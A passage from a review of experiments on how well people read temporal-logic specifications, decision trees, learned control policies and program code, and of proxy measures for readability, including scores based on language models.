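|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 min |
| Drew paths, no check | 66% | 36 min |
| Drew paths, software checked them | 67% | 40 min |

All three groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.453). The paper prints the test statistic as *F* = 0.0804, which would give a *p* of 0.92. A value of 0.804 gives the reported *p*, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The differences are not significant with either value.

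With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. By a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, the true effect of drawing checked paths could be from about 7 points worse to 17 points better. The experiment also lasted only one session, while much of the research that shows strong benefits from active learning covers a semester or more. Hurley and colleagues consider the measured accuracy unacceptable for most real uses.

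The paths people drew help to explain their mistakes. In the group without software checks, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification, with errors ranging from miscounting a time limit by one step to ignoring whole conditions. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn permitted paths when the specification was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. In the invalid case, the people who drew permitted paths and answered wrongly had concluded from their winning paths that all permitted paths win. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" had presumably relied on a losing path that the specification did not permit.

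One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and ask whether the specification would prevent that. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or having software display paths that barely meet the specification.

Size again had no significant effect on accuracy, though with ten specifications per person the test of size was probably weaker than before. Familiarity with formal methods also had no significant effect, but only seven participants rated theirs above 3 out of 5. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so this experiment did not reproduce the bias toward approval. Accuracy was 20 points higher than in the first experiment even though the specifications were longer, but the two results cannot be compared because the game was easier and participants chose between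 two answers instead of three. Only 32 percent of participants answered the hardest question correctly. It contained a negation, but other questions with negations, of similar or smaller size, had ordinary scores.

### What trained readers get wrong

Most participants in both experiments were new to temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people who had learned it. The idea for the study came from a talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to linear temporal logic and nobody in a partly trained audience noticed.

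Greenman and colleagues first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students on an applied logic course. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula. These are the shares of wrong answers, except in the last row, which gives the share of answers that showed a specific misreading, calculated from the paper's counts:

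| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Judge one run | 12% | 3% | 14% |

Writing a formula was much harder than reading one, and judging a single run was the easiest task. People made errors because they misunderstood what the operators mean. Length had little to do with it, since most of the formulas were very short.

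The most common misreading concerned "until". In "the light is red until it is green", the logic requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 wrote translations in which green might never come on. If a rule has the foraging robot hold its item until it reaches the nest, a reader with this misconception would think the rule allows the robot to hold the item and drive in circles forever. Others believed that red has to go off when green comes on, which "until" does not require.

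Readers also often read a formula without a time operator as a permanent rule, as if it began with "always", although it applies only to the first step. In another question, the formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. As with the lost item in the foraging robot's state machine, readers described the behavior they expected and overlooked a case that the text allows.

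Greenman and colleagues also found that students misunderstood an operator called "after", and that errors seemed to fall when the researchers renamed it "next state". Renaming the operator does not affect any size metric.

Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the answers about single runs and found a bias like the one in their own experiment: participants were worse at recognizing runs that broke a formula than runs that satisfied it. They also review older experiments on Z, another formal specification language. Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real-world things. They also found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a specification course recognized 89 percent of symbols but correctly interpreted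 only 63 percent of incomplete operations.

Recent work mostly tries to teach people to read formulas or to make reading them unnecessary. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents software that uses known misconceptions to choose exercises for each learner. *Tempus fugit* (2026) describes a computer game that teaches the basics of reading temporal logic. Its designers do not regard the game as a substitute for a course.

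*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for users who know what the robot should do but can't write the formula. They label example runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answer questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, even when there are millions of candidates. The introduction describes temporal logic as "compact and interpretable", but the method does not depend on the user being able to read it. Greenman's participants did best at judging single runs, although they compared the runs with a written formula and not with their own intentions.

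### Predicting one action from a logical sentence

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, gave people an easier task. Participants read a logical sentence about when an agent takes an action, looked at a situation, and decided whether the agent would act. The sentences contained no words about time. The researchers wanted to know which logical form people follow best, since many researchers assume it is disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a group of conditions joined by "and".

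The foraging robot drives to the nest or an item when a logical rule is true. In disjunctive normal form, the rule is "(holding an item and not at the nest) or (not holding an item and item in view)". An equivalent rule in conjunctive normal form, where "and" joins groups of alternatives, is "(holding an item or item in view) and (not holding an item or not at the nest)". Both versions have four conditions. The second half of the conjunctive version can also be written as "not both holding an item and at the nest", which applies the negation to a whole group.

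Twenty-five people recruited at MIT each answered 60 questions about highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. They read the logical rules in English, as indented lists. Booth, Muise and Shah included some agents that behaved badly, so that participants could not answer from common sense alone. One of these agents moved into the left lane when a vehicle was in it.

Participants were right 92.6 percent of the time and took 32.5 seconds on average. Disjunctive normal form was no better than the other forms in accuracy, speed or confidence, although most participants picked it or conjunctive normal form as the easiest. Longer sentences took more time and lowered confidence, but had no detectable effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.946). The subject matter affected accuracy, speed and confidence, and most people found chopsticks the hardest.

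Negation applied to a whole group of conditions was the only feature of logical form that significantly affected accuracy, and the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.046). In interviews, 23 of the 25 participants complained about "none of". The researchers had expected this wording to cause no trouble, because English has the word "nor".

This agrees with the results for decision trees and rule sets, where larger size also slowed readers but did not make them less accurate. However, Booth, Muise and Shah had planned to test two more logical forms and dropped both because the sentences were so long that people in the pilot studies were unwilling to work through them. The finding that length did not reduce accuracy therefore applies only to sentences that people were willing to read.

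## Experiments in which people predict a learned policy's actions

Booth, Muise and Shah asked people whether a single logical sentence meant that an agent should act. A learned policy covers every situation the agent might meet, so a reader has to find the part that applies before working out the action. Several groups of researchers have given people a whole learned policy for balancing a pole, scheduling tasks or driving a car, and asked what the agent would do.

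### Tracing a policy that balances a pole

In cart-pole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained decision trees and rule lists for this and three other tasks. Yes-or-no tests are hard to train this way. The usual methods improve a policy through many small changes to its numbers, and a small change to a threshold usually leaves the action exactly as it was. Silva and colleagues therefore trained a smooth version of each test:

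1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*β* · *x* − *φ*)))

Here *x* is the list of sensor readings, *β* gives each reading a weight, *φ* is the threshold and *α* sets how sharply the value rises from 0 to 1 around it.

After training, the researchers converted the smooth tree into one that people can read. At each test they kept only the input with the largest weight, divided the threshold by that weight, and made the answer yes or no. Each leaf kept only its likeliest action. The conversion can change what the policy does. In cart-pole the readable tree scored 499.5 points and the smooth one 500, but in a spacecraft-landing task the score fell from 97.9 to −88. Someone who reads the converted tree for the landing task learns little about the policy that did well in training.

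In the reading experiment, 15 people completed an online questionnaire. Each received a tree, a rule list and a neural network for cart-pole. For each policy, they worked out the action in five situations, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. They rated the tree and the rule list well above the network and finished sooner with both. Silva and colleagues report a test statistic of 26 for time, close to the maximum of 30, which would mean that all 15 people's times ranked the three policies in the same order.

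The network that people saw was much simpler than the trained one. Silva and colleagues binarized its weights, so that each took one of two values, to make the calculation "much easier and less frustrating". The network also had no activation functions, which let a neural network do more than multiply and add. This left a weighted sum, like the apartment price models in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments but with easier arithmetic. The result is conservative in that the full network would have been even harder to follow, and participants who saw it afterwards consistently said they would have given up. But because the experiment compared trees with a simple sum, it doesn't show how much harder a typical neural network is to follow.

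The paper and its appendices give no count of correct predictions, although every prediction had a right answer. The participants may have been faster and more accurate with the tree, or faster and equally accurate. Without the scores, the experiment measures only how quickly people finish a trace and how they feel about it.

### Choosing the next task

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, scored whether people's answers were correct. Their policies learn which task a worker or machine should do next by imitating human or simulated schedulers with different habits. The reading experiment used a small problem with three tasks, each with a utility of 1, 2 or 3. The schedulers follow a hidden habit, such as preferring the task with the highest or the lowest number.

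According to the main paper, 20 university students worked out which task a decision tree and a neural network would each choose. They were more often correct with the tree (*p* < 0.01), reached an answer sooner (*p* < 0.01), and rated it as easier to understand (*p* < 0.05). The averages appear only in a chart, so the text doesn't give the size of the advantage.

To compare two kinds of model, Paleja and colleagues sensibly used the smallest tree and the smallest network that imitated the schedulers almost perfectly. They then rounded the numbers in both to the nearest 0.25, which lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. The experiment therefore compares how hard the two models are to read when they perform equally well. Any difference in difficulty includes the effect of their different sizes, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of the kind of model.

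The tree's node count also doesn't reflect how much work a decision takes. The tree compares two tasks at a time. By the formula in the paper, the policy runs each candidate against every other, adds up the results and picks the task with the highest total. One decision takes six passes through the tree with three tasks and would take 90 with ten, though the tree stays the same size. A reader can probably skip some of these comparisons, but the work still depends on how many tasks are waiting.

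The supplement reports 35 responses but lists groups of 14, 11 and 15, which add up to 40. According to the supplement, each student received one of three versions of the models at random (ordinary, scoring each task separately, or pairwise) and used both a tree and a network. The main result compares the pairwise tree with the ordinary network, which by this description went to different students, but the statistical tests are meant for two results from the same student. The result points in the same direction as that of the 15 cart-pole readers, but the *p*-values are less trustworthy than they would be in a cleaner design.

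The supplement also reports one comparison, against a network that scores each task separately, in which people were not significantly faster with the tree (*p* = 0.37), though they were still more often correct (*p* < 0.05). The time a tree saves therefore depends on which network it replaces.

### What people can predict after watching

In both experiments, participants could see the policy throughout, so the scores measured whether they could work through it. Neither experiment shows whether they would have predicted the action without it. People are good at guessing what a moving thing will do next, and anyone who works near a robot can watch it, so a diagram is useful for prediction only if it improves on what people learn by watching.

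The foraging robot shows how high this baseline can be. Suppose it collects five items in ten minutes and changes state four times per trip, which makes 20 changes. An observer who knows nothing about the controller and predicts every second that the robot will do the same as a second ago is right 580 times out of 600, or 97 percent. If an experiment sampled moments at random, someone who had read the state machine could score only slightly higher.

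The reader has an advantage in situations that the observer has never seen. If the robot didn't drop anything during those ten minutes, the observer can't tell whether it would drive home or start searching after a loss, but the reader can find out from the table of states and transitions. A fair test therefore needs some moments when the behavior changes, some situations that don't occur in the recording, and a group of people who only watch.

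In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested people who only watched agents move around a grid with walls and colored blocks. The researchers wrote ten state machines to control the agents, with behaviors ranging from simple patrols to a search for all the green blocks. They also asked ten people to act out the same behaviors by hand, without seeing the code.

In one experiment, 25 people watched 20 steps of a human player and predicted the next five actions. Another experiment used the same setup with the state machines. There were six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. Nobody saw a diagram or any code.

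Jha and colleagues ran these experiments to evaluate their own prediction method, ROTE. A language model is given the recorded steps and writes many short Python programs that could have produced them. At each step, a program gives probability 1 − *ε* to the action it predicts and splits the remaining *ε* equally among the other actions, where *ε* is a small allowance for noise. ROTE calculates a program's weight by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the agent's actual actions, then multiplying the result by the program's prior probability. It then runs the programs with the highest weights and combines their predictions.

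On the state machines, ROTE's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's for the next step (*p* = 0.31) or for several steps ahead (*p* = 0.17). These *p*-values don't show that the two are equal, and the paper reports both accuracies only in charts. When predicting human players, ROTE was better than people at some repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were much better at anticipating a clockwise patrol or a player who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

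This difference suggests that a diagram might help most when a controller's rules are arbitrary or surprising, and least when it behaves as a sensible person would. People seem to recognize a purpose quickly and can then fill in the steps themselves. A rule such as "up if possible, otherwise down" serves no obvious purpose, but a reader would understand it at once from a single line. Automated searches often produce controllers with such rules. The DelFly's evolved tree, for example, made the aircraft turn slightly right by default.

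Jha and colleagues also moved the agents to a new map after 20 steps and kept the programs that ROTE had inferred from the old one. ROTE's accuracy fell but remained higher than that of the other automatic methods. The recorded steps had left some of the agents' rules undetermined, and those rules affected what the agents did on the new map. A person who had only watched the agents would presumably have the same trouble, unlike someone who had their code.

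Jha and colleagues instruct the language model to write concise programs because, in theory, the shortest program that explains some data is the best choice for predicting more of it. The argument is about which program probably produced the behavior, so it would hold even if nobody read the program.

The published experiments tested only people who watched. Their ten state machines would have suited a direct comparison with a second group that received the same 20 steps and the machine's diagram. The difference between the groups would have measured the value of reading the diagram.

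### Watching a car, then reading its policy

One experiment did include both. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) recruited 231 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched a one-minute video, then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they chose what the car would do next from five options, including "none of the above". They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

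After that, they did the same prediction tasks again with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person received one of four formats at random:

- a decision tree;
- a program of if-else statements with the same logic;
- a description in ordinary English, written by an earlier participant;
- a simplified version of that description, with indentation.

The researchers combined answers and confidence into a single score:

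score = (*c*₂₁*δ*₂₁ + … + *c*₂₄*δ*₂₄) − (*c*₁₁*δ*₁₁ + … + *c*₁₄*δ*₁₄)

The first number in each subscript is the phase, 1 for the video alone and 2 for the video with an explanation, and the second is the question. The confidence *c* runs from 0.2 to 1, and *δ* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each phase can contribute between −4 and 4 points, so the score runs from −8 to 8. Three imaginary participants show what it rewards:

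| Participant | Video alone | With explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on two questions, then on three, with confidence 0.6 throughout | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Right on all four both times, but confidence rises from 0.6 to 1 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Wrong on all four both times, but confidence falls from 1 to 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |

The third participant gets the highest score without ever predicting the car correctly. This scoring makes sense because operators who know they can't predict a car are safer than those who are sure and wrong. But the score mixes what people know about the policy with how well they judge that knowledge, and a designer looking for faults mostly cares about the first. Tambwekar and colleagues also report the number of correct answers in the second phase.

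By that count, the tree was best. People with the tree answered 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.14 more than people with the original text. On the combined score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the simplified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of it. The paper reports no significant advantage for the program in correct answers, so part of the program's lead on the combined score may come from changes in confidence.

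The tree and the program contain the same tests and actions, so the number of conditions could not explain why only the tree led to significantly more correct answers than the text.

The tree's advantage probably doesn't apply to everyone. Tambwekar and colleagues found that participants' experience with computer science changed the effect of the format. Their regression for correct answers has eight predictors, which fits three for the formats, one for the video, one for experience and three for the way experience changes the effect of each format. In such a model, the tree's lead of 1.26 questions holds only for people whose experience was coded as zero. For people with little experience, the paper reports a gain of 1.01 questions for the simplified text relative to the tree. If this figure is an adjustment to the lead, beginners did only about a quarter of a question better with the tree.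 If it is the difference itself, they did about one question worse with the tree. Either way, the tree mainly helped people who were already used to programs.

In contrast to their performance, participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program the hardest to use. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily value an explanation more when they can apply it successfully. In the block-programming experiment by Ritschel and colleagues, people also slightly preferred the design that others had used less well.

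Participants' comments suggest that an explanation can also do harm. One person wrote that the program made them "second guess [their] initial choice" from the video. A reader who can't parse a program may abandon a good guess and do worse than if they had only watched the video. Another participant found the tree helpful because it drew attention to the other car that most affected the policy, which was the closest one.

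The design allows Tambwekar and colleagues to ask how much each format adds to watching, but the results they report compare the formats with one another. No group repeated the predictions without an explanation, so some of the improvement between the phases could have come from practice. Practice would have helped all four groups alike and left the differences between them unchanged.

Half of the participants saw a first video in which the car crashed, and the other half saw the same policy drive the car to the finish line. The ending had no detectable effect on how well people predicted the car's actions, but those who saw it succeed had a more favorable attitude. People who watch a controller for a minute can form quite different opinions of it, because each sees only some of the situations it has to handle.

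### Steering rules and a picture of the road

A much smaller experiment shows what can go wrong without a group that only watches. To interpret neural networks that steer a car from camera images, its designers fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using quantities such as the car's speed and its distance from the center of the lane. They combined the paths through these trees across neurons to get short logical rules that describe the situation the network is responding to.

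Ten people then saw a camera image with the extracted rules and chose between two steering angles, or said they were not sure. One angle was the network's own, and the other was random but always in the opposite direction. People were right on 64.8 percent of the questions about one network design and 60.3 percent of those about the other designs.

The researchers take both figures being above 50 percent as a sign that the rules are useful. But the choice was always between left and right, and participants could see the road, so someone who ignored the rules and steered toward the middle of the lane would often have picked the correct angle. We can't tell how often, because the experiment had no group that saw the images without the rules. People might even have done better from the image alone.

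Participants could tick a box to say that the rules were not helping. For the better design, they left it empty 97 percent of the time, yet a third of their answers did not match the network's.

The difference between the designs weakly suggests that smaller trees are easier to predict. In the driving task, the trees for the higher-scoring design contained 66 decision rules, fewer than most of the five others, which had between 60 and 107 and averaged about 85. But the designs differ in much more than the number of rules, and with ten people, a gap of 4.5 points could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.1 if the two sets of scores are treated as independent). The researchers call the experiment minimal and ask for a more thorough one.

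### Size within one notation

Unlike the experiments on decision trees for animals, none of these experiments compared a small policy with a large one in the same notation. Silva and colleagues compared three kinds of policy, Paleja and colleagues compared two, and Tambwekar and colleagues compared four ways of presenting one policy. The results support the claim that a tree is easier to trace than a network, at least for people with some technical background, but they don't show that a tree with eight nodes is more readable than one with 30.

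Silva and colleagues could have tested people on policies of several sizes that performed about equally well. They trained trees with 2 to 32 leaves and rule lists with 1 to 32 rules, and found that size made relatively little difference to performance in the simpler tasks. Tambwekar and colleagues also had material for such a test. They had collected 200 descriptions of highway policies from online participants, each with a matching decision tree of up to 15 nodes.

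An even cleaner comparison was possible in cart-pole, where the full tree contains two redundant tests. In the lander's rule list, many lines can never apply because earlier lines cover their cases. The paper's main text omits these parts "for visual clarity", which implies that people find the pruned policies easier to read. Showing the unpruned versions to a second group could have tested this.

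## Metrics checked against human answers, and language models as stand-in readers

To check a size metric before relying on it, researchers can ask people questions about a sample of models, then look for a calculation that predicts from a model's text how well people did. If the prediction also holds for new models and new readers, a search program can use the calculation instead of a new experiment for every candidate. This is called calibrating a proxy. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues took a first step with their formula for statecharts, and other researchers have tried it with mathematical formulas and small classifiers.

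### Fitting a score to people's answers

In symbolic regression, a program searches for a mathematical formula that fits a set of data. Researchers often penalize size to try to keep the formulas readable. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, replaced size with a score based on how well people understood formulas.

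The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas and built a website that gave each visitor eight multiple-choice questions. Four tested simulatability. One of these gave the formula (5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) with *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28, and asked which option was closest to the output. The top of the fraction is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost −1, so the answer is −41. The other four questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it always has a value. Visitors also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers advertised the survey by email to university departments and on Reddit and Twitter, and received 334 responses, a total of 2,672 answers.

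Virgolin and colleagues then reduced each formula to four counts:

- *ℓ*, its size, counting every variable, constant and operation;
- *o*, its operations;
- *f*, its operations other than adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, such as a sine or a square root;
- *c*, the places where one of these functions acts directly on the result of another, as in sin(cos *x*).

They pooled the answers about formulas with the same four counts and dropped any pool with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each one, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear fit to these values gave a score in percent:

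score = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*f* − 4.5*c*

Here it is for two formulas of the same size:

| Formula | *ℓ* | *o* | *f* | *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| sin(cos(√*x*₁ + √*x*₂)) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 57.1 |

The two formulas are equally readable by node count, but their fitted scores differ by 19 points. The four functions account for 13.6 points of the gap and the cosine inside the sine for another 4.5. Size itself lowers the score very little. A 31-node formula that uses only ordinary arithmetic, about the largest that the survey's depth limit allowed, would score 65.4, which is still higher than the seven-node formula with the nested functions. If the fitted score is right, a search that minimizes size alone can easily pick the less readable of two formulas.

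On data points left out of the fitting, the score explained a little over half of the variation (*R*² = 0.545), with an average error of 26 percent. The 26 percent is probably relative to the true value, because an error of 26 points would fit that *R*² only if nearly all the true values were close to 0 or 100. If so, the typical error is 15 to 20 points for formulas like those in the table, about as large as the differences between them. The score can be used to show that nested functions are harder on average, but not to rank two particular formulas reliably.

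Virgolin and colleagues tested the fit by leaving out one data point at a time. This shows how well the score predicts kinds of formula left out of the fit, but the same visitors answered questions about the other formulas, and the researchers did not test the score on new people. They also did not separate experts from beginners, because they had few respondents and an uneven mix of expertise.

Multiplying correctness by confidence can hide confident mistakes. If 90 percent of readers answer correctly and their rescaled confidence is two thirds, the score is 60. The score is also 60 if 60 percent answer correctly and all readers are completely sure, although four in ten are then confidently wrong. A designer reading a controller to find faults would want to tell these cases apart. The scoring by Tambwekar and colleagues at least subtracts points for confident mistakes.

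The researchers then used the score in a program that searched for accurate, readable formulas, and compared it with the usual search for accurate, small ones. On 13 datasets, the search with the fitted score generally found more accurate formulas, which were often slightly longer but usually contained fewer functions. Virgolin and colleagues call these formulas "arguably" more interpretable, based on their own inspection. They attribute the gain in accuracy to the score's four ingredients, which let more kinds of formula survive in the search than a single count does. The gain therefore doesn't show that people understood the new formulas better.

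Virgolin and colleagues suggest using the same method for other models, such as decision trees. For behavior trees, the counts could include negated conditions, nodes with memory and adjustable probabilities, which a node count leaves out. But the weights would have to come from people's answers to questions about behavior trees, because controllers have no equivalent of formula features such as a sine inside a cosine.

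### Counting the operations a reader carries out

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tried to find one count that works for several kinds of model. They counted the operations a computer performs to get one output. In a decision tree, each test takes three operations: fetching the input, checking whether the node is a leaf, and choosing a branch. Reaching the leaf adds two more, so an answer at depth *d* takes 3*d* + 2 operations. In their example, an answer at depth 5 takes 17 and an answer at depth 10 takes 32. Every route through the foraging robot's decision tree takes eight operations.

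For trees, this count gives the same information as path length, but it also lets us compare a tree with a weighted sum or a neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim doubted that a proxy could support this kind of comparison.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the 930 who passed an addition check and confirmed that they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or no) and a small neural network with three hidden units. The inputs were meaningless numbers, so participants couldn't guess from common sense. For the logistic regression and the network, they filled in the result of each step. They then predicted the model's output after a small change to one input. Half of the right answers were "yes", so guessing would get each question right 50 percent of the time and both right 25 percent of the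 time.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues counted correct answers from hundreds of people, so their study is stronger evidence than the smaller experiments with learned policies that people can trace trees more easily than networks. After the input changed, people did no better than chance with the network, and some spent more than 30 minutes on it.

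The results for the operation count are mixed. People took longer as the count rose, most clearly when working out the original output. With decision trees, they also made more errors as the count rose, but there was no clear trend in accuracy for the logistic regression or the network. The counts for these two models did not overlap, so the experiment can't show whether the network was harder because it needed more operations or because it was a network. The abstract presents the effect on accuracy as general, but the results support it only for trees.

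Piltaver and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy with depth, so Slack and colleagues' result for trees is new. Piltaver's readers were mostly technical people sorting familiar animals with small trees. Slack's participants came from the general public and compared meaningless numbers, some of them negative, in trees grown without a depth limit. A longer path can therefore lead to more wrong answers even when the whole tree is on the screen, at least for readers like these. But Slack and colleagues judged the trend from a chart and did not report a statistical test of it.

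### Running time and length in bytes

Kohler and colleagues use a computer's effort as a proxy more literally. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks that already did well in control tasks, robot simulations and Atari games. The policies were weighted sums, neural networks, ordinary decision trees and oblique decision trees, in which each test combines several inputs.

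They translated the policies into plain Python programs that perform every operation in sequence, a step they call unfolding. They then measured the time a program takes to choose an action, as a proxy for how hard it is for a person to work out that action, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for how hard it is to read in full. Unfolding was necessary because, when the policies ran through an ordinary software library, those of the same kind had nearly the same scores however many parameters they had.

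The two proxies, running time and length in bytes, can rank controllers differently. Trees run faster than neural networks because the computer follows only one path through the tree, but a network can take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This matches Lipton's two senses of simulatability, but a designer who wants a single ranking still has to decide which proxy to use. Without data from readers, the designer can't tell how many extra bytes a shorter running time justifies.

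Both measures also differ from human effort in predictable ways. A computer multiplies 22.592 by 0.07 about as quickly as it compares the two numbers. A person can compare them at a glance but needs paper for the multiplication. Length in bytes penalizes meaningful names. Here are two versions of the foraging robot's rule list:

```
if h and n: a = 0
elif h: a = 1
elif v: a = 2
else: a = 3
```

```
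if holding_item and at_nest: action = open_gripper
elif holding_item: action = drive_to_nest
elif item_in_view: action = approach_and_grasp
else: action = wander
```

The first version takes 58 bytes and the second 162, so by length the first is almost three times as readable, although people in Piltaver's experiment strongly preferred trees with meaningful names. Comparing only programs that use the same style of names avoids the problem, but then the measure can't reflect the benefit of good names.

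Kohler and colleagues present their method as validated because it leads to the same conclusions as user studies. They cite several works for the claim that people find trees easier to understand than models built from equations. One of these, *On the Importance of Comprehensible Classification Models for Protein Function Prediction* (Freitas, Wieser and Apweiler, 2010), is a review and reports no experiment on readers. It sensibly argues that oblique tests are considerably harder for biologists to interpret because they involve equations with several variables. Another, a 2014 paper by Freitas alone, is also a review, and one of its themes is the drawbacks of judging a model only by its size.

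The ranking is probably right for tracing a single output. Slack's participants did best with trees, then the weighted sum, then the network. But ordering three or four kinds of model correctly is an easy test for a proxy, because most people in the field would have guessed that order. A search program has to choose between two trees or two state machines, and no human data supports Kohler's measures for those choices. The researchers also checked their proxies against the time software needs to verify a neural network's properties, but that is another computer measurement.

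### Rebuilding a program from its description

Researchers have started to use language models in place of human readers of code. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) introduces a score called LINT. One language model describes a program in ordinary English, under instructions to avoid programming jargon and line-by-line explanation. A second tries to rebuild the program from only this description and an account of the programming language. A third checks the description for jargon. Without these rules, the first model could dictate the code, and even a neural network would score as readable.

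The score is the average similarity between the original programs and the rebuilt ones:

LINT = (1/*n*) × [*B*(*π*₁, *π*₁′) + … + *B*(*π*ₙ, *π*ₙ′)]

Here *π* is an original program, *π*′ is its rebuilt version, and *B* measures how similarly the two behave, from 0 to 1. One version of *B* is the share of situations in which both programs choose the same action. Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles. They had the second model make five attempts at each program and kept the best.

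The evaluation of LINT did not include human readers. It checked whether LINT gave lower scores to obfuscated programs, which are deliberately made hard to read, on the assumption that they are less readable. The evaluation started with ten small C programs, including ones that compute factorials and sort lists. The obfuscated versions were winning entries in a contest for unreadable code. The plain versions all scored 1 and the obfuscated ones all scored 0.

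In at least one of these pairs, LINT correctly rated the plain program as more readable where a line count would have favored the obfuscated one. The plain program for listing subsets takes 13 lines, and the obfuscated one takes four dense lines. But the plain programs solve textbook problems. If a description makes clear that a program computes factorials, a language model can write one from memory, so a perfect score may mean only that the first model recognized the task. A controller newly produced by an automated search has no textbook version for a model to recall.

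The second test is closer to robotics. Bashir and colleagues took 20 policies that a search program had produced for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which each player directs a group of units, and ten that people had written for it. They obfuscated these by adding useless lines that did not change what the policy did. The table shows how often the original and rebuilt policies chose the same action:

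| Policies | No useless lines | Some added | More added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search | 94.5% | 86.6% (10 lines) | 73.2% (23 lines) |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% (38 lines) | 85% (71 lines) |

The score fell at each step, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. For the policies found by search, the score with 23 useless lines was 73.2 percent, about the same as when they compared each policy with another chosen at random from the same set (73.3 percent). With that many useless lines, the description was no more help in rebuilding the policy's actions than picking a different policy at random.

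However, adding useless lines also makes a program longer, so a line count would put the three versions of each policy in the same order as LINT. This test therefore doesn't show that LINT measures anything more than length. Bashir and colleagues could have tested this by obfuscating policies without changing their length, for example by giving parts of a policy misleading names.

The paper's worked example raises another doubt, because part of the similarity between the original and rebuilt policies did not come from the description. The original policy trains its workers upward, its light units to the left and its heavy units toward the enemy. The description mentions none of these directions, but the rebuilt policy contains all three. The second model may have matched them by chance in one of its five attempts, or it may have used prior information about what such policies usually look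 like. Bashir and colleagues also tested a language model that received a description of the game map but not of the policy, and its programs were much less similar to the originals on average. Guessing is therefore not the main explanation for the high scores, but it may have contributed to them.

A high LINT score shows that the program's text contains enough information for a reader with GPT-4's knowledge and patience to work out roughly what it does. People also need this information, but they tire, skip lines and forget the beginning of a long program. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from the policies, which would make the score too high. The score could also be too low if the programming language was missing from the model's training data. They say studies with people should remain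 the standard.

They also warn against using LINT as a search objective, because the search could find ways around the rules about jargon. A similar risk applies to any calibrated score, including the one that Virgolin and colleagues used in a search. Virgolin and colleagues fitted their score on randomly generated formulas, and a search that keeps raising it will tend to move toward formulas on which it is wrong.

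### Whether language models and people find the same code hard

To stand in for a human reader, a language model has to find the same code difficult that people do, though it doesn't have to be good at reading code. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models meet this requirement, using data from an earlier experiment in which 63 students and professional developers read short pieces of Java code and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. The participants claimed to understand the code in 69.5 percent of 444 cases, but got at least half of the questions right in only 50.2 percent.

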